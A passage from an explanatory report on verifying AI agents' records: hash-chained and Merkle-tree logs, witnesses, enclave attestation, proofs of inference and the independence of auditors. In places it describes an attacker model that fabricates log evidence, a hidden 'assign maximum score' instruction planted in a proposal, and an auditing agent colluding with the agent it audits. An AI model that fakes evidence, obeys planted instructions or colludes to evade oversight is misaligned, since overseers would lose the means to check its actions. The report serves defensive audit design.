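- **It depends on an honest operator.** Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The researchers compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched exactly. Without such copies, the operator controls both accounts.
- **The harness can deceive the model too.** In 14 further runs, the researchers changed failing test results into passing ones before the model saw them, so the ledger's record of model traffic contained the same lie. The ledger also held the exit code of each test program, a number that indicates success or failure. These codes exposed the lie in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.
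- **An attacker can exploit the comparison rules.** A model that knew the rules got 35 fabrications past them by reusing genuine sentences from the log. After a one-line repair, all 50 of its next attempts failed.

All the runs involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little direct evidence about a billing agent that operates for months. But the underlying problem is probably common. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. To support a claim about completeness, an operator will usually have to add a second record. The insurer already has one of the insurance claims the billing agent submitted, and the access log of the hospital's records system may be the best one for the patient files the agent read.

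### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators often make:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Identifiers in the run records for the model, its tool definitions and controls such as approval steps, all matching the versions in force | Whether documentation of the model also covers the system's controls |
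| "Every external action is logged." | A log with the details of each action, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | A grant from the authorisation server that a user approved, that covers the action and its details, and that was valid when the action ran | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
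| "The agent follows policy P." | The text and version of the policy in force, applied to complete records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and a hash chain that match keys and a saved log state held by another party, plus a comparison with a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is literally tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
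| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions." | The name and version of the tested system, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a rerun with the same software versions | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

The baseline in the last row matters because a buyer who sees only a detector's overall score can't tell whether it does worse than a simple rule on some of the data. Zhao reran part of CatchBench in which a detector looks for agents with more permissions than their tasks need. One detector scored 0.654 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Its scores on the six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of them it did slightly worse than a rule that flags every agent.

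Nobody has yet measured how well auditors do with the whole method. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and re-signing what remains. Researchers could then measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly reported a violation, and how long each check took.

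## How can an auditor trust a log and know which model ran?

An operator that keeps its own log can rewrite it. Signatures alone do not prevent this, because the operator has the signing key and can sign the new version. An auditor will notice the change only if the operator has already given someone else a commitment to the original contents. The commitment can be a single 32-byte hash.

### Hash chains

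In a hash chain, each entry gets a link that depends on everything before it. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a typical method. The software joins a string of zeros to the first entry and hashes the result to get the first link. It then joins that link to the second entry and hashes again, and so on to the end of the log.

Suppose the billing firm's log has eight entries. Entry 4 records the unapproved change of instructions, and entry 5 records the $4,100 claim. If the firm deletes entry 4, every later link changes, and an insurer that noted the last link a week ago will find that it no longer matches. Kao proves that two different logs cannot end in the same link unless someone finds two inputs with the same hash.

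If nobody outside the firm recorded a link, the firm can delete entry 4, recompute the links after it and present a chain that passes every check. The newest entry is also vulnerable, as it was in Shaw's crash tests. In tests for *Agent Flight Recorder*, researchers edited and deleted events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. Checking the chain detected the tampering at every position except the last event.

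Chains also make it awkward to check a single entry. To confirm that entry 5 belongs to the log, the insurer needs every entry after it. In a log with a million entries, most of those would concern other patients.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree solves this. The software hashes each of the eight entries, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. In the table, h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined together.

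| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, **h6**, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12, h34, h56, **h78** |
| Fours | **h1234**, h5678 |
| Root | h12345678 |

To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the firm sends the insurer the entry and the three hashes in bold. The insurer then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 5 to get h5.
2. It joins h5 to h6 and hashes them to get h56.
3. It joins h56 to h78 and hashes them to get h5678.
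4. It joins h1234 to h5678, hashes them, and compares the result with the root it already has.

If the firm had changed the amount to $4,400, h5 and every hash computed from it would be different. The hashes supplied for this check are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

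The insurer gets its copy of the root from a signed tree head, in which the log's keeper signs the root, the number of entries and the time. The keeper issues a new head as the log grows, and a consistency proof shows that the new log still begins with the old one. Suppose the insurer has a head from when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The keeper sends h1234, h56 and h78, and from these the insurer can compute both the old root and the new one. If both match the signed heads, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order.

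### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest keeper can still maintain two logs. The billing firm might show the hospital a version in which somebody approved the change of instructions, and show the insurer a version without the change. Each version has valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so neither customer can tell that anything is wrong. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested ten of these forks, and neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of them without an outside reference.

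The remedy is a witness, an independent party that countersigns the log's tree heads. The witness remembers the last head it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing the next, so it will countersign only one of the two versions. If the hospital and the insurer both insist on its countersignature, the firm cannot show them different logs. Trying to do so is also risky for the firm, because anyone who obtains two different heads for the same number of entries, both signed by the firm, has proof of misconduct.

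A witness needs only the hashes, so it never has to read a patient's bill, but it also cannot tell whether an entry is true. Because a witness can be bribed or hacked, a cautious relying party might ask for countersignatures from several witnesses with different owners.

### From web certificates to AI agents

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described hash-chained audit logs for computer forensics in 1999. Such a log can protect entries made before an intruder takes over the computer, but the intruder controls what goes into it afterwards, a limit they recognized and that still applies. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how tree structures make such logs efficient to check.

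Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013, made the method public infrastructure. A browser connecting to a bank relies on a certificate from a company that vouches for the bank's public key. These companies sometimes issue certificates to the wrong party. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public Merkle-tree logs, where the bank can look for any in its name that it did not request.

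SCITT (RFC 9943) is a more recent IETF standard that extends the idea from certificates to signed statements in general. An issuer signs a statement, and a log adds it to its tree and returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can check that the log accepted the statement, without asking the issuer.

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies both standards to AI agents. In AGTP, a proposed protocol, a "governance platform" issues each agent's identity. The platform's log must accept five types of event: issuing an identity, revoking it, and suspending, reinstating or deprecating an agent. The insurer could use the log to check whether the billing agent's identity was valid on 14 April, but would not find the $4,100 claim there, because the draft does not require platforms to log what agents do.

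An agent cannot forge its own audit trail because the platform signs the entries, as Hood argues. But the platform could forge it, because it writes, signs and keeps the log, and the draft bars outsiders from submitting entries. If the agent's operator owns the platform, the main protection is an outside witness, and the draft leaves the witness protocol to a later version.

The draft has other problems. It requires an agent's identifier to be the hash of its identity document, and the log has to check this before accepting the document. But the platform is supposed to insert the log's receipt into the document before computing the identifier, and inserting the receipt would change the hash. The draft also misreads Article 12 of the EU AI Act as requiring cryptographically verifiable records. The draft was due to expire on 27 November 2026 unless renewed.

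### What tamper-evidence costs

In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) tested a prototype that applies a policy to AI requests and found that the cryptography adds very little overhead, less than making sure that a record survives a crash. For each decision, the prototype gives the caller a signed receipt that includes whether the record has reached permanent storage. The caller can later use the receipt to challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

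| System | Work done for each record | Typical delay | Capacity or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao | Hash and sign a fixed-size record | 28.4 microseconds | About 35,000 records a second on one thread |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Hash chain, with a Merkle tree for every 100 events | About 48 microseconds | 512 bytes per event, against 272 for a plain log |
| Beshane, without waiting for the disk | Write and sign a receipt | 142 microseconds | 27,193 requests a second |
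| Beshane, waiting for the disk | The same, after the record is in permanent storage | 16 milliseconds | About 242 requests a second |

Waiting for the disk made the typical delay 113 times longer. Going from four threads to eight left capacity unchanged and doubled the typical delay to 32 milliseconds, because the prototype assigns places in the log one at a time. These limits matter little for a single billing agent, because its language model is far slower. A platform that kept one log for thousands of agents would probably have to save records in batches or split the log.

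Auditing also takes little computing time. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checking one inclusion proof took about 4 microseconds. All the figures in the table come from single machines with artificial workloads. Performance claims in this field also deserve some suspicion, because the first published version of Beshane's system contained a dummy cryptographic proof, and its released software did not reproduce the reported results. Beshane removed the proof and rebuilt the system.

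*Agent Flight Recorder* uses a public blockchain instead of a witness. After every 100 events, it publishes a hash that covers the newest tree and all earlier trees. In tests, comparing logs with these published hashes exposed all ten forks. The researchers estimate the cost per 100,000 events at $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

The advantage of a blockchain is that two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whose log to trust. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties with an agreed auditor. For example, an insurer and a hospital could easily name a witness in their existing contract. Either way, someone has to store the full entries, because if the operator loses them, the published hash shows only that some record once existed.

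### Remote attestation

The log entry for the $4,100 claim gives the agent's version as billing-agent/4.2, but that is only text the operator's software wrote. As noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, a log can prove that a request took place without proving which weights served it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they largely determine how it behaves. An operator could have a financial reason to misreport which model ran, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

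Remote attestation uses hardware to identify the software that is running. Many recent processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how a public funding agency could use one. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot write proposals to please them. A rejected applicant may still want proof that the agency used the model and rubric it had approved. The design works like this:

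1. **Measurement.** When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the program, the model's weights, the rubric and the standard prompt. The resulting hash is the measurement, and it would change if anyone altered a single weight.
2. **Signed report.** The processor signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The report also includes a random number chosen by the checker, so that the agency cannot reuse an old report.
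3. **Session key.** Software inside the enclave creates a new signing key, and the attestation report certifies it. A signature made with this key must then have come from the measured software.
4. **Signed result.** The enclave signs the evaluation together with hashes of the proposal, the full input and the output.

An auditor who receives this bundle makes five checks. The report's signature must trace back to the processor's manufacturer. The measurement must match a reference manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency signed and put in a public log when it adopted its policy. The evaluation must match its signed hash, and the hash of the original proposal must match the file in the agency's submission system. The timestamp must come from a trusted authority and be earlier than the dispute.

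Before the evaluation, software outside the enclave strips hidden text from the proposal, in case an applicant has planted an instruction such as "assign maximum score". This software could also remove an important paragraph. The bundle therefore includes hashes of the proposal before and after cleaning, so an auditor with the original file can repeat the cleaning and compare the results.

Bicakci also notes that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained its own manifest, and would prefer a regulator or standards body to hold it. The proposal is a design without a prototype.

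In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that addresses one of the insurer's original questions, whether the model in use is the version an auditor examined. The developer sends encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. Neither can read the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model and the test. Later, a second enclave loads the model for use and stops if its hash differs from the audited model's. Each user then gets a signed record linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

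Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on an Amazon cloud service. The enclave could not use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, so it produced only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while a GPU without an enclave produced 202. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the difference came from the missing GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. They expect an overhead as low as fivefold with GPUs that support enclaves.

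Memory limits also meant that the test used a compressed version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. In the protocol, an enclave can certify that the compressed model was made from the uncompressed one, so that a developer can have the first audited and deploy the second. The certificate does not show that the two behave alike, so an auditor looking for rare failures should probably insist on testing the deployed version.

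### Where attestation can fail

An attestation depends entirely on the processor and its manufacturer. Researchers have broken enclaves by observing side effects such as timing, by interfering with them while they run, and by giving processors false information about where data sits in memory. According to noze, NVIDIA's documentation for the enclave mode of its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its scope. This is a serious gap when the operator under audit owns the machine, because the operator can spend as long as it likes attacking the hardware.

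Running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers would make it harder to forge the results, because an attacker would have to break all of the chips to forge every result. But the weights and test questions would then be in several enclaves, and breaking any one of them would leak both. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable. They seem to me an acceptable standard for a $4,100 claim, but a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty would have good reason to want stronger security.

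Even an intact enclave provides evidence only about the software inside it. If the billing firm runs the model in an enclave but files claims from an ordinary server, the server can file a claim the model never wrote. As a partial remedy, *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests putting the gateway that carries out the agent's actions in the enclave with the recorder. An auditor could then check that the gateway was running a published program that records every action passing through it, but actions that bypass the gateway would still go unrecorded.

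Attestation also does not establish whether the approved model is any good. Bicakci's examples are a poorly trained model, a flawed rubric and biased training data, all of which would pass the five checks.

Enclaves can at least make it easier to test for such problems without exposing secrets. Until now, each kind of audit has needed its own protocol, but *Cove* offers reusable components for audits in which several parties hold private material. Another proposal, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, would use an AI model as the trusted third party.

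### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model to get an output) requires no trust in hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as the root of a Merkle tree. For each reply, it then proves that those weights produced the reply from the given prompt. The checker does not need the weights and, if the proof is zero-knowledge, learns nothing about them.

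These proofs turn the model's computation into equations and test them at random points. For example, suppose a provider claims that (x + 2)(x + 3) equals x² + 6x + 6. The right answer is x² + 5x + 6, and the two agree only when x is 0. A checker who picks a random whole number from 0 to 999 for x will catch the error 999 times out of 1,000. The provider has to commit to its calculations before it learns x. Real systems combine a vast number of equations and pick from a far larger range. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, calculates an error probability of about 1 in 10³¹ for each round of the proof.

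Ordinary inference is unsuitable for this because it uses rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests the server handles at once. The provider has to serve a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always gives the same result. This version loses some accuracy. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

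Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a rival system called FlashProve in November. A company called Attestable had announced its own system in August. The table uses Solberg's figures for the first two systems, except for FlashProve's overhead, which comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Attestable's figures are the company's own early results, as noze reports them.

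| | Sable | FlashProve | Attestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion) | Gemma 4 31B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 44 tokens a second | About 111 tokens a second | 53 tokens a second |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times | Not published |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB | 4 to 8 MiB |

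The systems ran different models under different conditions, so their speeds can't be used to rank them, but they do show how fast the field has moved. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights. The full-block measurements in *NanoZK* (2026), from March, covered only a single block of a very small model. By November, Sable could prove a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. That is still too expensive for every message, but trivial compared with a disputed $4,100 claim. The whole-number model always gives the same result from the same prompt and random seed, so an operator that had kept both could probably wait and prove only the claims that somebody questioned.

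Each system has its own gaps:

- **Sable is not zero-knowledge.** Its proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model. For now it suits auditors of open models.
- **FlashProve checks less of the reply.** By default, a proof covers one token. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It does not check random sampling, and if someone cuts a reply short, the rest still passes as a complete reply.
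- **Attestable has published too little to check.** As of August, it had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its tests.

No proof of inference covers what happens after the model's output. The billing firm could prove that the model wrote "$4,100" and have other software file a claim for $41,000. The proof also identifies the model only by its commitment, so an auditor who tested version 4.2 has to confirm that the commitment belongs to version 4.2. Even if the model invented the charges, the proof would be valid, because it shows only that the model produced the output.

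### Fingerprinting a model

An auditor who has a copy of the model can use statistical tests, which need less computation than cryptographic proofs. One method, TOPLOC, hashes features of the intermediate values that the model computes while producing its answer. The auditor repeats the computation and checks whether the values approximately match. They will rarely be identical, because of the same small variations that complicate cryptographic proofs, so the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow.

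A simpler test with invented numbers shows how this choice sets the error rates. An auditor gives the deployed model and a reference copy the same 200 passages and compares their most likely next tokens. Suppose an honest operator's model disagrees with the copy on 1% of passages, while a compressed substitute disagrees on 9%. If the auditor flags any model with nine or more disagreements, the test will wrongly flag an honest operator about once in 5,000 tests and miss a substitute about once in 200. Lowering the threshold catches more substitutes but flags more honest operators.

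The 9% disagreement rate is realistic for some substitute models. FlashProve's whole-number model disagreed with the 16-bit original on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, according to Solberg. A more careful substitute might disagree no more often than hardware running the correct model does, and then no threshold would separate the two. An operator that recognises the test passages can also answer them with the correct model and use a cheaper one for everything else, so an auditor would do better to sample real traffic.

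*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on private inference, which lets a provider run a model without seeing the user's prompt. It checks the provider's work with a few extra tokens of computation. This adds little overhead, but only for someone who already uses private inference.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into a model's text. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses watermarks that anyone can detect, in a system where one agent challenges another to prove its identity and current state. A watermark might help the insurer identify whose model wrote a claim. But if the provider uses the same watermark for every version, the insurer cannot use it to tell version 4.2 from version 4.3.

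## How independent must an auditor be?

Suppose the billing firm hires an outside company to audit its April claims. The auditor uses its own AI agent, which runs on the same model as the billing agent and reads logs that the billing firm exported. The auditor is independent in the usual sense, since it is a separate business. But its agent may overlook the same errors as the billing agent, and the billing firm could have edited the logs.

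In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue that a yes or no cannot describe this situation, so they grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. The "substrate" in their title is the set of components a system depends on, such as its model, tools, safety filters and hosting.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI and the audited system share? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
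|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operator reviews its own work | The same model and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same company and reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or model provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Nobody after a witness has countersigned the log, but the provider could have invented entries before that |
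| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable rights of access | No trained component; the auditor also uses fixed rules that anyone can rerun, and gets the data by its own route | Only someone who can defeat remote attestation |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. The audit of the April claims scores 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its grade is 0.

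If either side refuses to disclose its components, the second score cannot exceed 1. A person who rechecks a bill by hand shares no software with the agent, so that check scores 3 for components. The third score is that of the weakest record the auditor's conclusion depends on. Whatever the scores, a named person must sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

### Why nine AI judges can be worth two

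A second reviewer is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the errors of n reviewers have an average correlation of r, the reviewers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The correlation is 0 when one reviewer's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when all of them fail on the same cases. Nine reviewers are therefore equivalent to nine independent reviewers when r is 0, but to only one when r is 1.

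Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judgments of nine models from seven families were. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli marked the answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When the models chose the better of two chatbot replies, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

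Ghanem and Al-Bander work backwards from the rounded result that nine judges are worth two votes. This requires 1 + 8r to equal 4.5, so the correlation r is about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth 2.26 votes, and no panel could be worth more than about 2.3.

Part of the problem is that some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators would be worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three language tasks, about twice as many as the AI panel.

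### How much a different vendor helps

Choosing an auditor whose AI comes from a different company may only slightly reduce the risk of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, agree more often when both are wrong. In Kohli's first task, though, the two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

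Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 open models from five families. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on true and false claims from its internal values. Choosing two models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

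Correlation matters less here than one might expect because two reviewers can also make the same mistake by chance. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20% of false claims:

- If their errors are independent, both accept 4% (0.2 × 0.2).
- A correlation of 0.36 adds 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 5.8 percentage points, for a total of 9.8%.
- Cutting the correlation to 0.26 reduces the total to 8.2%.
- Halving each reviewer's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

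So the insurer might gain more from an accurate auditor than from an unrelated one. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models also tend to have more correlated errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The auditor gives two models a statement and its opposite, such as "the bill matches the treatment record" and "the bill does not match the treatment record". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false statement.

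### Why more reviewers may not remove a shared error

Suppose an agent misses 100 of every 1,000 faults, and 90 of those would get past every system built on the same model. A hidden instruction that fools the model might be one of them. A second reviewer built on that model will catch nearly all of the other ten faults but none of the 90. More reviewers built on that model will not catch the 90 either. An unrelated reviewer with the same 10% miss rate would miss only about ten of the original 100.

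This argument assumes that some faults are certain to get past every reviewer in the family. In a comment on the paper, Taiko Toeda pointed out that correlations between pairs of reviewers cannot establish this. Some faults may instead be harder to catch, with each new reviewer still having a small chance of catching them. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44, up to 4.6% of faults get past nine reviewers if some are certain to be missed, but only 0.9% do in one version of the alternative. Researchers would have to test panels of at least three reviewers to tell the two explanations apart.

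Kohli's results are weak evidence that some errors are very widely shared. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. But some questions were ambiguous, so the human majority may not always have had the better answer.

### A procurement agent under five audits

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their grades to a hypothetical agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags discrepancies. The table gives the modelled chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed. The three grades are for control, shared components and evidence, in that order.

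| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction suppresses a flag | Duplicate invoice with a changed payee | Operator rewrites the log | Auditing agent colludes with audited agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different models, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
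| Regulator's auditor, different models, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different models, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

The researchers calculated all of these figures from inputs they chose, without auditing an agent. For the internal team in the first row, they assumed that 90% of the faults the agent misses would also escape any reviewer from its model family, as in the example above. This gives the second agent a 9.9% chance of catching a fault. They also assumed that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches, so the chance that a fault is caught and reported is 5.9%. Other values they consider plausible give results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

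The 77.3% in the last row is the outside firm's worst result. It depends on the assumption that only 5% of misses are shared. The researchers took that figure from the top of the range engineers expect for diverse electronics. If the firm's models shared errors as much as Kohli's judges did, its worst result would be 45.8%.

The internal team's worst result is zero, because the last two faults leave no trace in logs that the operator or provider can rewrite. This result is more robust than the 5.9% because it doesn't depend on either assumed percentage. But the model doesn't include any checks that people make themselves, so the first row shows what a second agent adds, not what a good internal audit team would find.

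The model may also overestimate the benefit of changing vendors. It assumes that two versions from one model family share 70% of their misses, a correlation of about 0.68, but the correlation for Kohli's same-family pairs was about 0.44. The 90% assumption for two copies of an identical model may well be realistic, but neither Kohli nor Gorbett and colleagues tested that case.

### What a record covers

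An auditor can have authentic evidence and still misjudge how much it covers. Certisyn, a company that sells verification services, recorded hashes of what it found at 3,413 public addresses. It excluded 82 because the readings may have been partial. In 74 cases its software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit for one reading. A hash of only the first part of a file can be correct, signed, witnessed and attested, but it is not evidence about the rest of the file.

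Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore adopt a declared-scope rule, which Certisyn proposed. Each record that supports a conclusion must state three things:

- whether the reading finished;
- which population of records or events it came from;
- what the party that made it left out, and why.

Without the scope statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part of the record they read. For example, if the hospital's access log might have been cut off at 10,000 rows, the auditor could not conclude that the billing agent opened no other patient files. The statement does not affect the grades, because an operator can forge a complete record and attest an incomplete one.

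The figures come from Certisyn's assessment of its own register. They show that agents' logs are cut short in practice, but not how often.

### Is the lowest grade a fair summary?

The case for using the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved clean report has to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor can issue that report however good the logs are, and forged logs can mislead an honest auditor.

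This reasoning works only if a 2 on one scale means about as much protection as a 2 on another, and nothing guarantees that. Splitting one level of the control scale into two would change the overall grade of some audits, even though the audits themselves had not changed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of grades, comparing each summary with the modelled worst case after putting both on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the three grades overstated the protection in 92.2% of combinations, and taking the lowest grade did so in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 15.6%, but understated it more often than the lowest grade did (34.4% against 23.4%). These results are a good argument against averaging but a weak one for preferring the lowest grade to the product, a choice the researchers defend partly because the lowest grade is easier to read. The test also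 relies on their model's assumptions without checking them.

Summarizing an audit by the lowest of its three grades discards a lot of information. In the procurement table, the internal team with different models and the regulator's auditor with the provider's logs both get a 1, but the internal team has at least a 51.6% chance of finding each of the four faults, while the regulator's auditor has no chance of finding two of them. The paper's minimum for high-risk systems, a 2 on every scale, would reject that internal team but accept an audit that scored 2 on all three, even though such an audit could have as little as a 45.8% chance of finding a given fault. The researchers call these minimums placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades. An insurer could reasonably use the lowest grade to decide what to ask about first, but not to rank auditors.

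### Payment and access

Most outside audits of algorithms score 2 for control because the audited company pays the auditor. Financial auditors have long had the same problem. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Andersen was afraid of losing Enron as a client. The paper concludes that the audited company should ideally neither choose the auditor nor pay it directly.

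*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) also considers the prospect of repeat business a threat to independence. But it expects a market of private auditors to expand faster when demand rises and to offer a wider range of skills.

Brundage and colleagues would accept for-profit auditors, with safeguards common in finance. The fee should not depend on the result. Auditors should face limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, disclose their financial ties, and observe a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues would not exclude every expert with ties to a developer, because too few qualified auditors might remain. These safeguards would have ruled out much of Andersen's arrangement with Enron. They would do less to reduce an auditor's fear of losing a client, since even an auditor on a fixed fee may want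 next year's contract.

A developer can also put pressure on auditors it does not pay. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats. Companies can also influence an audit's questions and restrict who reads the results. According to *Outsider Oversight*, Pymetrics helped frame the questions in an audit of its own product, and HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading its audit results.

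### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the main international standard on who may certify AI governance. BSI, the UK's national standards body, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. According to ISO (2025), it applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers of management systems.

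NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of the requirements in the two standards:

- **Consulting:** a certifier may not advise its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- **Internal audits:** it may not carry these out for a client, even under another name such as "assessment".
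- **Waiting periods:** staff who have advised a client should normally stay out of its certification for at least two years.
- **Money:** the certifier must show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, and it needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' revenue.
- **Competence:** the audit team must understand AI and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system.

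The client still pays the certifier. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 4* (2016) repeats the general standard's warning that a "client paying for certification is a threat to impartiality." ACCREDIA (2019), the Italian accreditation body, singles out certifiers that have few clients or depend on one important client.

Ghanem and Al-Bander note that ISO/IEC 42006 covers only the first of their three scales. A certifier could therefore meet the standard's independence rules while using the client's own AI model to examine logs that the client can edit. The certificate also covers the organisation's processes, not a particular AI system. The insurer could learn from it that the billing firm has a procedure for approving changes to its agents, but not whether anyone followed that procedure on 10 April.

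## Who may audit AI developers, and what have audits found?

In the United States, almost anyone can work as an AI auditor. California will require some auditors to register from 2029, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has already had unusually good access to the developer Anthropic, and concluded that one of Anthropic's public reports had understated how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. However, Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

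| Law (all 2026) | What it does | Main date | Must developers have an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
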